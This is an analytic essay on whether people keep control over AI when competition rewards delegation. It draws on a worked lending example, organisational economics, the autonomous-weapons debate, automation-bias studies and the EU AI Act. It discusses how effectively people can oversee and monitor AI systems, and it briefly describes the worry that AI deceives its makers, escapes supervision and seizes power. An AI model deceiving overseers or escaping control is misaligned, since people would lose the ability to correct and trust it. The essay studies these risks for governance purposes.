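# Human control over AI under competition, and whether people could still choose otherwise

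## The question and its background

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) under competition is a problem in AI governance, the field that studies how companies, governments and the public should manage AI. The problem arises because an organisation that lets AI systems make its decisions can often work faster and more cheaply than one that keeps people in charge. Customers and investors move to the faster organisation, and the faster state gains a military advantage over its rivals. People can lose their role in decisions this way even if nobody wants that to happen.

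The debate contains two questions. The first, whether human control can last under competition, is empirical. The answer depends on how much a competitor gains by handing decisions to AI and on whether competitors can hold one another to an agreement. The second is whether "choosing differently" means anything if nobody could do it and stay competitive. This depends on what words such as "choice" and "control" require, so no forecast can settle it. Human control can last even when competitors have no viable alternative. If patients refuse to visit a clinic that has no doctor, competition keeps doctors in charge because no clinic could stay in business without them. A company with no serious rival may also hand every decision to AI out of convenience, even though it has plenty of alternatives.

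Two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, bear on the second question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote of the companies that build the most advanced AI, "The labs could choose to stop." Twelve days earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he had reviewed the share prospectus of one of those labs, Anthropic. He read it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's managers have the authority to stop tomorrow but expect to lose to rivals if they stop alone. People disagree about whether that leaves the managers a real choice.

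### Agents, companies and states

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little help. It can read files, run other software, send messages and sometimes spend money. Most agents run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how the agents people use to work on their behalf then hand dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. Delegation means letting an AI system take decisions that a person used to take. For example, a credit score is advice while a bank clerk is free to ignore it, but the bank has delegated the decision once the clerk is gone and the score alone determines the outcome.

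A few companies build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google is the third large American developer. Several Chinese companies compete with them. These firms sell AI to other competing organizations, from banks to armies, and they also compete with each other by using AI agents to help build their next models. The governments of the United States and China both treat a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength, so a government that considers restraining its companies also has to consider its rival.

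In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the research group AI Impacts lists three ways in which AI could outdo people at making decisions: it may decide better, more cheaply or faster. Any one of these can be enough reason to take the person out. An AI agent that needs a person's approval has to wait for it, and the person needs a salary and sleep and handles one case at a time. The price of the AI's work also keeps falling in a way that wages do not. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

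### Two lenders

Suppose two lenders serving the same city each receive 1,000 loan applications a day and use the same AI system, which reads each application and recommends approving or rejecting it. At the manual lender, a loan officer reviews every application and decides. The automated lender lets the AI decide. The figures that follow are invented, but the same arithmetic works with other figures.

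If an officer needs 20 minutes per application and costs $40 an hour, each review costs about $13. The manual lender needs 42 officers on eight-hour shifts and spends about $13,300 a day on their reviews. If the AI costs ten cents per application, both lenders pay $100 a day for it, and the automated lender pays nothing more. The automated lender's customers get an answer within a minute, while the manual lender's customers wait until the next day, or longer if the officers fall behind.

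The officers may be worth the money. If a bad loan costs $5,000, review pays for itself as long as it prevents a net one bad loan in every 375 applications. The figure is net because officers also turn down borrowers who would have repaid, and overrule the AI when it was right. While the system still makes many mistakes that people can spot, the manual lender may make more money than the automated one. As the system improves, the officers find less to correct, and their own errors cancel out more of the benefit. Eventually, review makes the decisions slightly worse and still costs $13 a case. The manual lender can keep its officers after that, but it must charge higher interest or accept a lower profit, while the automated lender tries to win over its customers with lower rates and quicker answers.

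At this stage, the automated lender's owners are still in control. They write the lending policy, and they can change it or switch the system off. The policy may even be followed more reliably than at the lender across the street, where 42 officers each read it a little differently. But competition can also push owners to automate the policy decisions themselves, since a lender whose AI adjusts the policy every hour may beat one whose board meets once a quarter. Returning to human officers also gets harder once they have found other jobs and interest rates are set for a business without them.

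On the second question, the manual lender's owner can still choose differently from her competitor, but only for as long as her money lasts. No law forbids her to keep her loan officers, and nobody has threatened her. A rule requiring both lenders to employ loan officers would remove the cost disadvantage of human review, but she cannot pass such a rule by herself.

Armies face similar competitive pressure with less room for error. Requiring an officer to approve each shot at an incoming missile may be a useful safeguard against mistakes, but it stops working when missiles arrive faster than the officer can review the information on the screen.

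### How much people have delegated so far

The best figures on delegation to AI come from the AI companies, which use their own products more heavily than almost anyone else. Because these figures describe delegation where it has gone furthest, they are a poor guide to its extent in banking or medicine.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, in which it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) used that figure in its headline. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave another figure from the amended version of early November, that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures the code's quality or usefulness.

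Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. So the 90% figure is compatible with engineers deciding as much as before and only typing less.

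A second, more direct measure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026 to try to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successors. 杨 reported the results in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of the work, but did not act with full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

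According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at the same time in August. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, and its monitoring systems blocked roughly one in 47,000. That ratio measures how often the monitors stopped an agent, which may differ from how often the agents went wrong. A billion decisions in a month is about 32 million a day. If people had to approve each one and took ten seconds over it, Anthropic would need more than 11,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The manual lender's method of using a person for every decision is already unworkable there. People are left to set goals, watch samples and step in when something looks wrong.

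In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

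Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or exceeds skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at judging which goals to pursue. Claude is improving at a task between these two, choosing what to do next, which is much of a researcher's daily work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an internal test of these choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

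METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research and development. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate. Still, a rival would have to take even a factor of 1.4 seriously, because a lab working at that pace does in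 five months what used to take seven.

There is less evidence from outside the labs. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. This counts against the idea that people give AI the chores and keep the important decisions. However, the study covers only Claude users, and people who delegate a consequential task may still make the important decisions themselves.

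### Losing control to a system that obeys

Much of the public worry about AI concerns a different event, in which a system with aims of its own deceives its makers, escapes their supervision and takes power. Anthropic itself has raised a version of this worry. In a passage The Decoder quoted, it said that if AI systems build their successors, small faults in their aims could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

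The automated lender's AI applies the policy its owners wrote, reports honestly and shuts down on request, yet the loan officers are still gone. AI Impacts distinguishes two routes to a world in which AI makes most decisions, and infers that humans would lose control of the future in such a world. In the first, people hand decisions to AI because competence matters and AI has more of it. In the second, AI systems take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate the situation. The two routes call for different remedies. Better training could in principle produce an AI that never seizes decisions, but it would not bring the loan officers back. It might even lead lenders to replace them sooner, because there is less reason to pay someone to check a more trustworthy system.

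AI Impacts records a good objection to the inference, which is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. A driver who follows a navigation app's route has not lost control of the journey. The objection holds as long as the owner has a will for the software to carry out and can tell whether it is doing so. It therefore applies fairly well to the automated lender in its early days, but less well to the economy that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had in mind in 2014, where machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. There, Christiano wrote, "it becomes increasingly difficult for humans to directly control what happens". Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave this slow loss of control its usual name, gradual disempowerment.

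The two routes can also combine. Anthropic warned investors, Europa Press reported, that the data it uses to judge its own pace arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. A company in that position, with rivals close behind, has less time to find out whether its systems actually obey.

### The main answers

People who have thought about the problem tend to give one of four answers. Some hold that lasting control is impossible because, as long as handing one more decision to AI gives a competitor an advantage, somebody will do it, and the others must follow or drop out.

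Others expect people to keep control of AI through agreements, an idea that gained support with the 2026 calls to slow AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one such proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Labs would adopt common limits on their models and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

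A third group would rely on loyal AI, meaning systems that serve particular people so faithfully that those people can delegate as much as any competitor does and still get what they want. Others reply that humans never had the control they are afraid of losing. They argue that nobody voted to rebuild cities around the car, and that a town that voted against it would still have had a motorway built past it.

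## Formal control and effective control

Anyone who argues that people are about to lose control, or that they never had it, needs to say what control is, but few writers on AI do. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note that even long discussions of the danger don't say what there is to lose. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

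Each part of the definition excludes a kind of case that isn't control. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw, even though she got what she wanted, because she had no reliable way of getting it. A child may achieve all her goals without being in control if her parents chose them for her.

The definition concerns people's own aims rather than their command over machines. So people might keep control of something they care about, such as the food supply, without directing the AI systems that help run it. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. Although no machine has replaced the judge, such a court can no longer count on reaching sound verdicts.

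### Four conditions

Chin and colleagues set four conditions for being in control. The automated lender from the previous section is a useful example for applying them.

To have control, the owners must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. If they wrote the lending policy five years ago and can no longer rewrite it, they have lost control, even if the software still follows it exactly.

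They also need a working control loop, in which they find out what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then check again. A lender that learns about defaults a year late has a slow loop. If its only figures on bad loans come from the AI that made the loans, the problem is worse, because a fault in the AI may also hide the evidence of that fault.

"Requisite variety" is a term from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who argued in 1956 that a system can stay on course only if its range of responses matches the range of things that can push it off. A heater that copes with a mild winter but not with a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. A lender's board that meets once a quarter has the same problem as the thermostat if the AI adjusts the lending policy every hour, because the policy can change more than 2,000 times between meetings. Chin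 and colleagues add that a system's variety depends on what it will do, which may be less than what it can do. For example, a heater's spare capacity won't warm the room if the owner has set it never to run at full power.

The last condition is that the parts of the system pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company sets routes and pays bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. It stays in control as long as their aims match its own in matters that affect the company. The lender's owners fail this condition if they want loans that borrowers repay but the AI tries to make as many loans as possible.

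Variety and alignment often conflict. If a driver must phone for permission at every closed road, the company can be sure he follows its wishes, but the parcels arrive late. A lender faces the same trade-off when it decides how much its AI may do without asking.

One weakness of the definition is that it lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "attainable" and "reliable". A manager could therefore stay in control on paper by wanting less each year. The clause about foregone conclusions rules out the extreme case, in which she wants whatever the AI was going to do anyway, but not this gradual lowering of her goals. It also leaves open whether control requires a real alternative, which is a separate dispute.

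### Meaningful human control

An older phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases one on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

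Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts were different. Their clearest example of failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A lending system that predicts default from postcodes could fail in the same way. It might give good results for years, then misjudge solvent newcomers who move into a poor street.

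Tracing means being able to follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood the system well enough to bear responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility goes back to the decision to drink. Likewise, a pilot has to check before take-off whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to offices. The tracing condition is not met by a manager if the firm names her as responsible for a system that she does not understand and cannot change.

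On this theory, putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may lack the information or the options to influence anything, as when the job consists of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The theory also doesn't require a person at every decision. The automated lender could meet both conditions without any loan officers if its system responds to the owners' reasons and somebody there understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or legislators rather than of the operator, so a system can be under meaningful human control even if its operator has no such control. A system under meaningful human control can also still pursue bad ends.

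Tracing is better suited to assigning blame than to showing whether anyone can still change what a system does. Suppose the lender's owner understands her system perfectly, knows it is making too many risky loans, and keeps it running because she expects to lose her customers otherwise. Tracing would identify her as responsible, but that doesn't make it any easier for her to stop.

### Is more control always better?

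In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) describes control as a matter of degree. It can be direct, like turning a steering wheel, or indirect, like instructing a chauffeur. It can hold in all circumstances or only in favourable ones. It also has several aspects: whether the system follows people's wishes, whether they understand it and can monitor it, how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Different people may have different kinds of control. At a bank, the software supplier may understand the lending system, the compliance department may monitor it, and the credit manager may have the power to switch it off. Each has some control, but possibly none of them has enough.

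Nyholm observes that people admire self-control and condemn control over other persons. When an AI system works as an extension of its user's agency, controlling it resembles self-control and may be good in itself. He applies this to organisations too, so an army unit that loses control of its weapons shows a lack of self-control as a group. Nyholm doubts that robots that look and behave like people will ever be persons, but he thinks that complete mastery over them would symbolise something ugly, and that it is better not to build them without a strong reason.

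More direct control can also be less safe. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop and it immediately stops in traffic. Giving up direct control therefore isn't always a loss.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal control is the recognised right to decide, such as a vote, a veto or the authority to switch a system off. Effective control is the ability to make outcomes follow one's decisions, including decisions to change course. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

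Economists studied the gap between formal and effective control long before companies could delegate to AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a disaster. The boss has the right to decide. Her effort gives her a probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability *e* of learning it. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

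The boss earns *B* from her favourite project and, on average, *αB* from the subordinate's favourite. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. With *g(E)* as the cost of informing herself, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*.

In the middle term, (1 − *E*)*e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed and the boss isn't, which is the share of decisions the subordinate really makes.

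Now put the lender's credit manager in the boss's place and the AI in the subordinate's, with each loan application as one decision. Suppose at first that the manager has studied an application well enough to judge it 60% of the time, and that the AI can judge it 80% of the time. A few years later the AI has improved, the manager has many more files on her desk, and the probabilities are 5% and 95%. (These numbers are invented too.)

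| | Manager 0.6, AI 0.8 | Manager 0.05, AI 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager decides | 60% | 5% |
| The AI decides | 32% | about 90% |
| Neither can judge, so no loan | 8% | about 5% |

She has the same rights in both columns. She can overrule the AI on any application, and no loan goes out without her approval. But in the second column she approves nine loans out of ten because she has no better information than the AI's recommendation.

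This can happen even if the manager is neither lazy nor gullible. In the model, the value to her of becoming slightly better informed is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *α* measures how closely the AI's interests match hers and *e* is the probability that the AI knows the answer. If *α* is 0.9, raising *e* from 80% to 95% reduces this expression from 0.28*B* to 0.145*B*, which nearly halves the benefit she gets from studying another file. Raising *α* lowers the benefit further, so she has the least reason to check an AI that is both capable and closely aligned with her interests.

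Whether she should worry depends on *α*. When *α* is 0.9, moving from the first column to the second lowers her expected payoff, not counting her own effort, from about 0.89*B* to 0.86*B*, which is a small loss in exchange for hardly having to read anything. When *α* is 0.5, her payoff falls by about a third, from 0.76*B* to 0.50*B*. The boss in the model knows *α*, but a real credit manager has to estimate it from cases she has studied herself, and in the second column she has few of them.

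Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. A boss with many subordinates can give each of them less attention. A boss facing a deadline stops investigating sooner and accepts the proposal, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. Competition can produce overload and urgency at once. A lender under pressure to cut costs gives each manager more files, and a lender whose rivals answer within a minute can't let a manager keep a file overnight.

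The subordinate in the model puts in less effort when he expects the boss to overrule him, so the boss gains something by interfering less. This doesn't apply to an AI system. A credit manager can check hers as often as she likes without reducing its effort, which favours human control, although checking still takes her time.

The model's percentages measure who picks the outcome in each case, which is narrower than effective control. If the manager tightens the lending policy and the AI's approvals change the same afternoon, she may have plenty of effective control even though she makes only 5% of the individual decisions. If the approvals don't change, that share overstates her influence. We therefore have to specify the level at which someone is in control, as Chin and colleagues also insist.

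### Who controls a company

Courts have dealt with the same gap for more than a century, because the people who sign a company's decisions are not always the people who make them. In American law, a shareholder with more than half of the votes controls the company, so the disputes are about shareholders with fewer. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) compares two tests for settling them. Under a formal test, a judge looks mainly at voting power and control over the board. Under a functional test, the judge treats control as a question of fact about who directs the company's conduct, and may consider contracts, senior positions and how the parties have behaved.

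A board can have the right to refuse an executive but no effective control over him, as a famous Delaware case shows. Charles Guth was president and chairman of a company called Loft in the 1930s, though he owned only about 11% of its shares. He took a business opportunity for himself and argued that Loft's board had allowed it. The judge found that any such approval was worthless, because Guth ran the company "as though he were its sole proprietor" and hardly any director would have dared to question him.

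Since 1948, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has defined control functionally, as the "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies", whether that power comes from shares, a contract or something else. Laster finds the same approach in every comparable statute he examined, from banking to insurance. But in 2025, after two rulings involving Elon Musk, Delaware's legislature adopted a formal definition under which a minority shareholder needs at least a third of the votes to have control, well above Guth's 11%.

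Laster is a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery and decided some of the functional cases himself, so he is not a neutral historian of the dispute. The formal test has the practical advantage of letting judges dismiss weak lawsuits early. Under the functional test, they may need a trial to find out who was in charge. Regulators of AI decisions face a similar choice. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a bank gives its loan officers the right to overrule the software, but finding out whether the officers really decide anything takes much longer.

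Legislators wrote the functional tests to reach the person behind a figurehead. If loan officers merely sign what the AI recommends, the person behind them might be the owner who wrote the policy, or perhaps the software supplier. If the AI also sets the policy, however, there may be no person behind them.

### People who check automated decisions

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that they rested on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, make faulty systems look acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame when something goes wrong.

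Green wrote before today's language models came into use, but researchers have kept studying the problem that most worried him. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

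The finding about effort fits the Aghion–Tirole model, in which a boss checks less when checking takes more effort. It suggests small details of office procedure could matter a lot. If a loan officer can accept the AI's recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the lender has made it harder to disagree, even though the officer still has the right to.

However, labelling data for an experiment differs greatly from approving loans for a living. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, who earn more by working faster and had no stake in the result. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four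 studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no reason to check carefully.

This is fairly good news for an experienced loan officer with a reasonable workload. But most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which is hard, and judging who will repay a loan is a prediction. Expertise also doesn't protect people completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

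Reviewers can also err by giving a tool's recommendations too little weight. The same work cites research by Megan Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions when they received a tool that scored defendants' risk, and later drifted back towards their old habits. Those judges clearly kept effective control, but that does not show that defendants were better off, since people with effective control can still ignore good recommendations.

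Rare errors are a further difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns systems that are "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It reports two studies of people judging an AI's output and concludes that it is not easy to give them useful help. Suppose that the lender's AI is wrong once in a hundred applications. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each application sees 24 a day, so she meets an error about every four days. She has to read the other 95 or so applications as if the AI might have been wrong about each one. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, she meets an error about every eight weeks.

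In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which must act before or during an operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which detects or corrects failures afterwards or at the level of policy. A lender that lets rejected applicants appeal to a person has oversight. A reviewer whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made may provide neither, only a "veneer of human oversight". Manheim and Homewood don't think this is inevitable, but they want whoever builds such a system to give a reasoned argument that the reviewer can do what the law or the company expects.

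### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, so the automated lender would fall under the article if it did business in Europe. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

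The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

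Article 14 requires more than a right to overrule the system, because overseers must also be able to interpret its output. But it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors they must catch. It doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions, except for some biometric identification systems, where two people must confirm a match. The automated lender could therefore comply without rehiring its 42 loan officers. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act assumes human oversight is effective, without evidence or clear definitions, and leaves standards bodies to work out what counts as effective.

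However, the Act binds every lender in the European market, and the manual lender's owner could not impose such a rule by herself.

### The veto that nobody uses

A manager who never overrules her AI may still have effective control over it, because a veto can work without anyone using it. A majority shareholder may go for years without voting against the directors, but they still take care not to upset her because she can replace them. Laster quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who calls this kind of control "latent". Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that counting how often a boss overrules her staff underestimates her authority, since they don't propose what they know she will reject.

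Even a boss who can't tell good projects from bad ones can benefit from a veto. In one version of the model, three projects are worth considering and one of them would lose the boss money. She doesn't know which, but she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't the bad one. This only works if she can verify the proof. A credit manager could do the same by demanding pay slips and tax returns with each of the AI's recommendations, but an explanation the AI made up afterwards wouldn't help her.

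A boss may also approve a proposal she knows she disagrees with, because the matter is small and she wants to encourage initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, though the two look the same from outside because the boss signs in both cases.

An unused veto shapes behaviour only if those subject to it adapt to it. Directors adapt because they want to keep their jobs. An AI system may adapt if its developers retrain it on decisions that people overruled, or if it can predict what a reviewer will accept. A lending model that nobody retrains produces the same recommendations whether or not anyone holds a veto over it.

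The person with the veto must also be likely to notice when she should use it, which the manager who reads 5% of the files may not, and she must be able to bear the cost of using it. In one arrangement Aghion and Tirole describe, the subordinate acts without permission and the boss can stop him afterwards at a cost, so she does so only when the damage exceeds that cost. If shutting down the lending system for a day costs $200,000 in lost business, a sensible manager tolerates any fault that does less harm than that. The cost rises once the loan officers have left, because nobody can process applications during the shutdown. She then uses her veto only for disasters, even though her contract gives her the same authority as before.

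A veto can leave its holder worse informed. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's keeps information from her, because she might use it to overrule him. If she gave up the right to overrule him, he would have no reason to hide it. So the reply holds best where the boss can check the facts for herself or where the two sides' interests are close, which is also where she least needs a veto.

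### Telling the two kinds apart

One can find out who has formal control by reading the contract, the company's rules or the law. Effective control has to show up in behaviour, and an organisation can test for it.

To test control over individual decisions, the lender can mix dummy applications with deliberately wrong AI recommendations into the ordinary ones, without telling the officers which they are. Suppose it plants 200 of these among 10,000 sound recommendations. If the officers overrule 150 of the 200 and only 2% of the sound ones, their review is catching most of the wrong recommendations. If they overrule 10 of the 200 and 500 of the sound ones, or 5% of each, their review is no better than overruling at random. The officers have the same right to overrule the AI in both cases. Counting vetoes would be misleading, because officers would issue about 510 in the second case and only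 350 in the first.

This test has to run under normal conditions, with the usual number of files and the usual time for each. An officer who catches every planted error on a quiet training day may miss most of them in a busy week.

Aghion and Tirole suggest some signs that are easier to check, such as whom the decisions benefit and whom in the organisation others try to win over. If mortgage brokers used to take the credit manager to lunch and now learn how to word applications for the software, they evidently think the software makes the decisions.

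To test her control over the general course, the manager can order a change that the AI would not have made by itself. She might tell it to stop counting expected bonuses as income. A week later, she checks a sample of new loans, using records that don't come from the AI. If the loans have changed as she intended, she has effective control at that level, however few applications she reads. If they haven't, she should find out why before she needs to give a more important order.

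She then has to keep the change in place for a few months. If borrowers leave for a rival that still counts bonuses and she has to withdraw the order, the market limits her control, even though the software did exactly what she ordered.

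## How competition removes options from each actor

Competition can shift loan decisions from people to software through two mechanisms, incentive and selection. Under incentive, a lender's owner expects to lose customers to a faster rival, so she dismisses her loan officers before that happens. Under selection, she keeps them, but her business grows more slowly than her rival's, so people decide a shrinking share of the city's loans. Selection doesn't require anyone to be afraid or greedy, or even to notice the rival. Even if every lender kept its original policy, software could end up deciding nearly all the loans.

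An owner who acts out of fear may be wrong about her customers, and a good survey might persuade her to keep her officers. But a survey won't help an owner whose business is shrinking through selection, because she may already understand her position perfectly.

### How long a choice stays open

Suppose the manual lender and the automated lender each start with half the market, and the manual lender grows by 7% a year while the automated one grows by 10%. After *t* years, the ratio of the manual lender's size to its rival's is (1.07/1.10)^*t*. The manual lender still has 43% of the market after ten years and about 20% after 50. If it grows by 5% a year and its rival by 30%, its share falls to about 11% after ten years. In the first case, the owner's grandchildren can still reconsider the policy of lending manually, but in the second, the owner may have to decide within a few years whether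 to keep it.

The manual lender grows in both cases. At 7% a year, it is 29 times its original size after 50 years. So a falling share doesn't force a lender out of business unless survival depends on relative size. It might depend on that if, for example, the larger lender can outbid the smaller one for staff and software, or if borrowers come to expect an answer within a minute. The share still matters for the city as a whole, because it is the proportion of loans that people still decide.

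Selection can also favour the manual lender if human review prevents rare disasters. Suppose the automated lender grows by 10% in nine years out of ten and shrinks in the tenth, when a software fault coincides with a recession. If it shrinks by more than about 17% that year, the manual lender, growing steadily at 7%, does better over the decade. But if the manual lender grows at 5% and the automated lender at 30%, the automated lender has to lose about 85% of its business in the bad year before the manual lender does better. The manual lender also has to survive until the bad year comes.

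How long the manual lender can keep her officers depends on her slack, meaning whatever lets an actor bear a cost that its rivals avoid. If she earns $20,000 a day before paying the $13,300 for review, she can keep them indefinitely. If her rival's cheaper loans push her earnings down to $13,000, she loses $300 a day, and a reserve of $1 million lasts about nine years. If they fall to $8,000, the same reserve lasts about six months.

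Customers can also give a lender room to keep human review. If the lender approves 600 of her 1,000 daily applications, review adds about $22 to the cost of each loan, and some borrowers would pay that to have a person read their application. A monopoly has this room because its customers can't switch to a competitor, and a law can create the same room by imposing the cost of review on every lender.

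Competition doesn't always reduce caution. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that use the same provider's AI compete partly by investing in safety, and they generally invest more than would be best for them as a group. But competition also lowers their profits, leaving them less to invest. A lender whose customers can see and value careful review may therefore gain from offering it, if price cuts have left enough money to pay the officers who do it.

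### What human review costs

All of this depends on how much an organisation gives up by keeping people in charge. Some of the best evidence comes from software companies. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

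By April 2026 the company's developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less detailed, with reviewers leaving a written comment on 21% of changes, down from 39%.

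From these figures, we can roughly estimate that if the company had kept the old number of changes per reviewer, it could have handled about 1.5 times its earlier volume, or half of what it actually handled. A rival that let software review the rest would have shipped twice as many changes. He and colleagues measured how much code the developers produced, not what it was worth to customers, so the rival wouldn't necessarily be twice as valuable.

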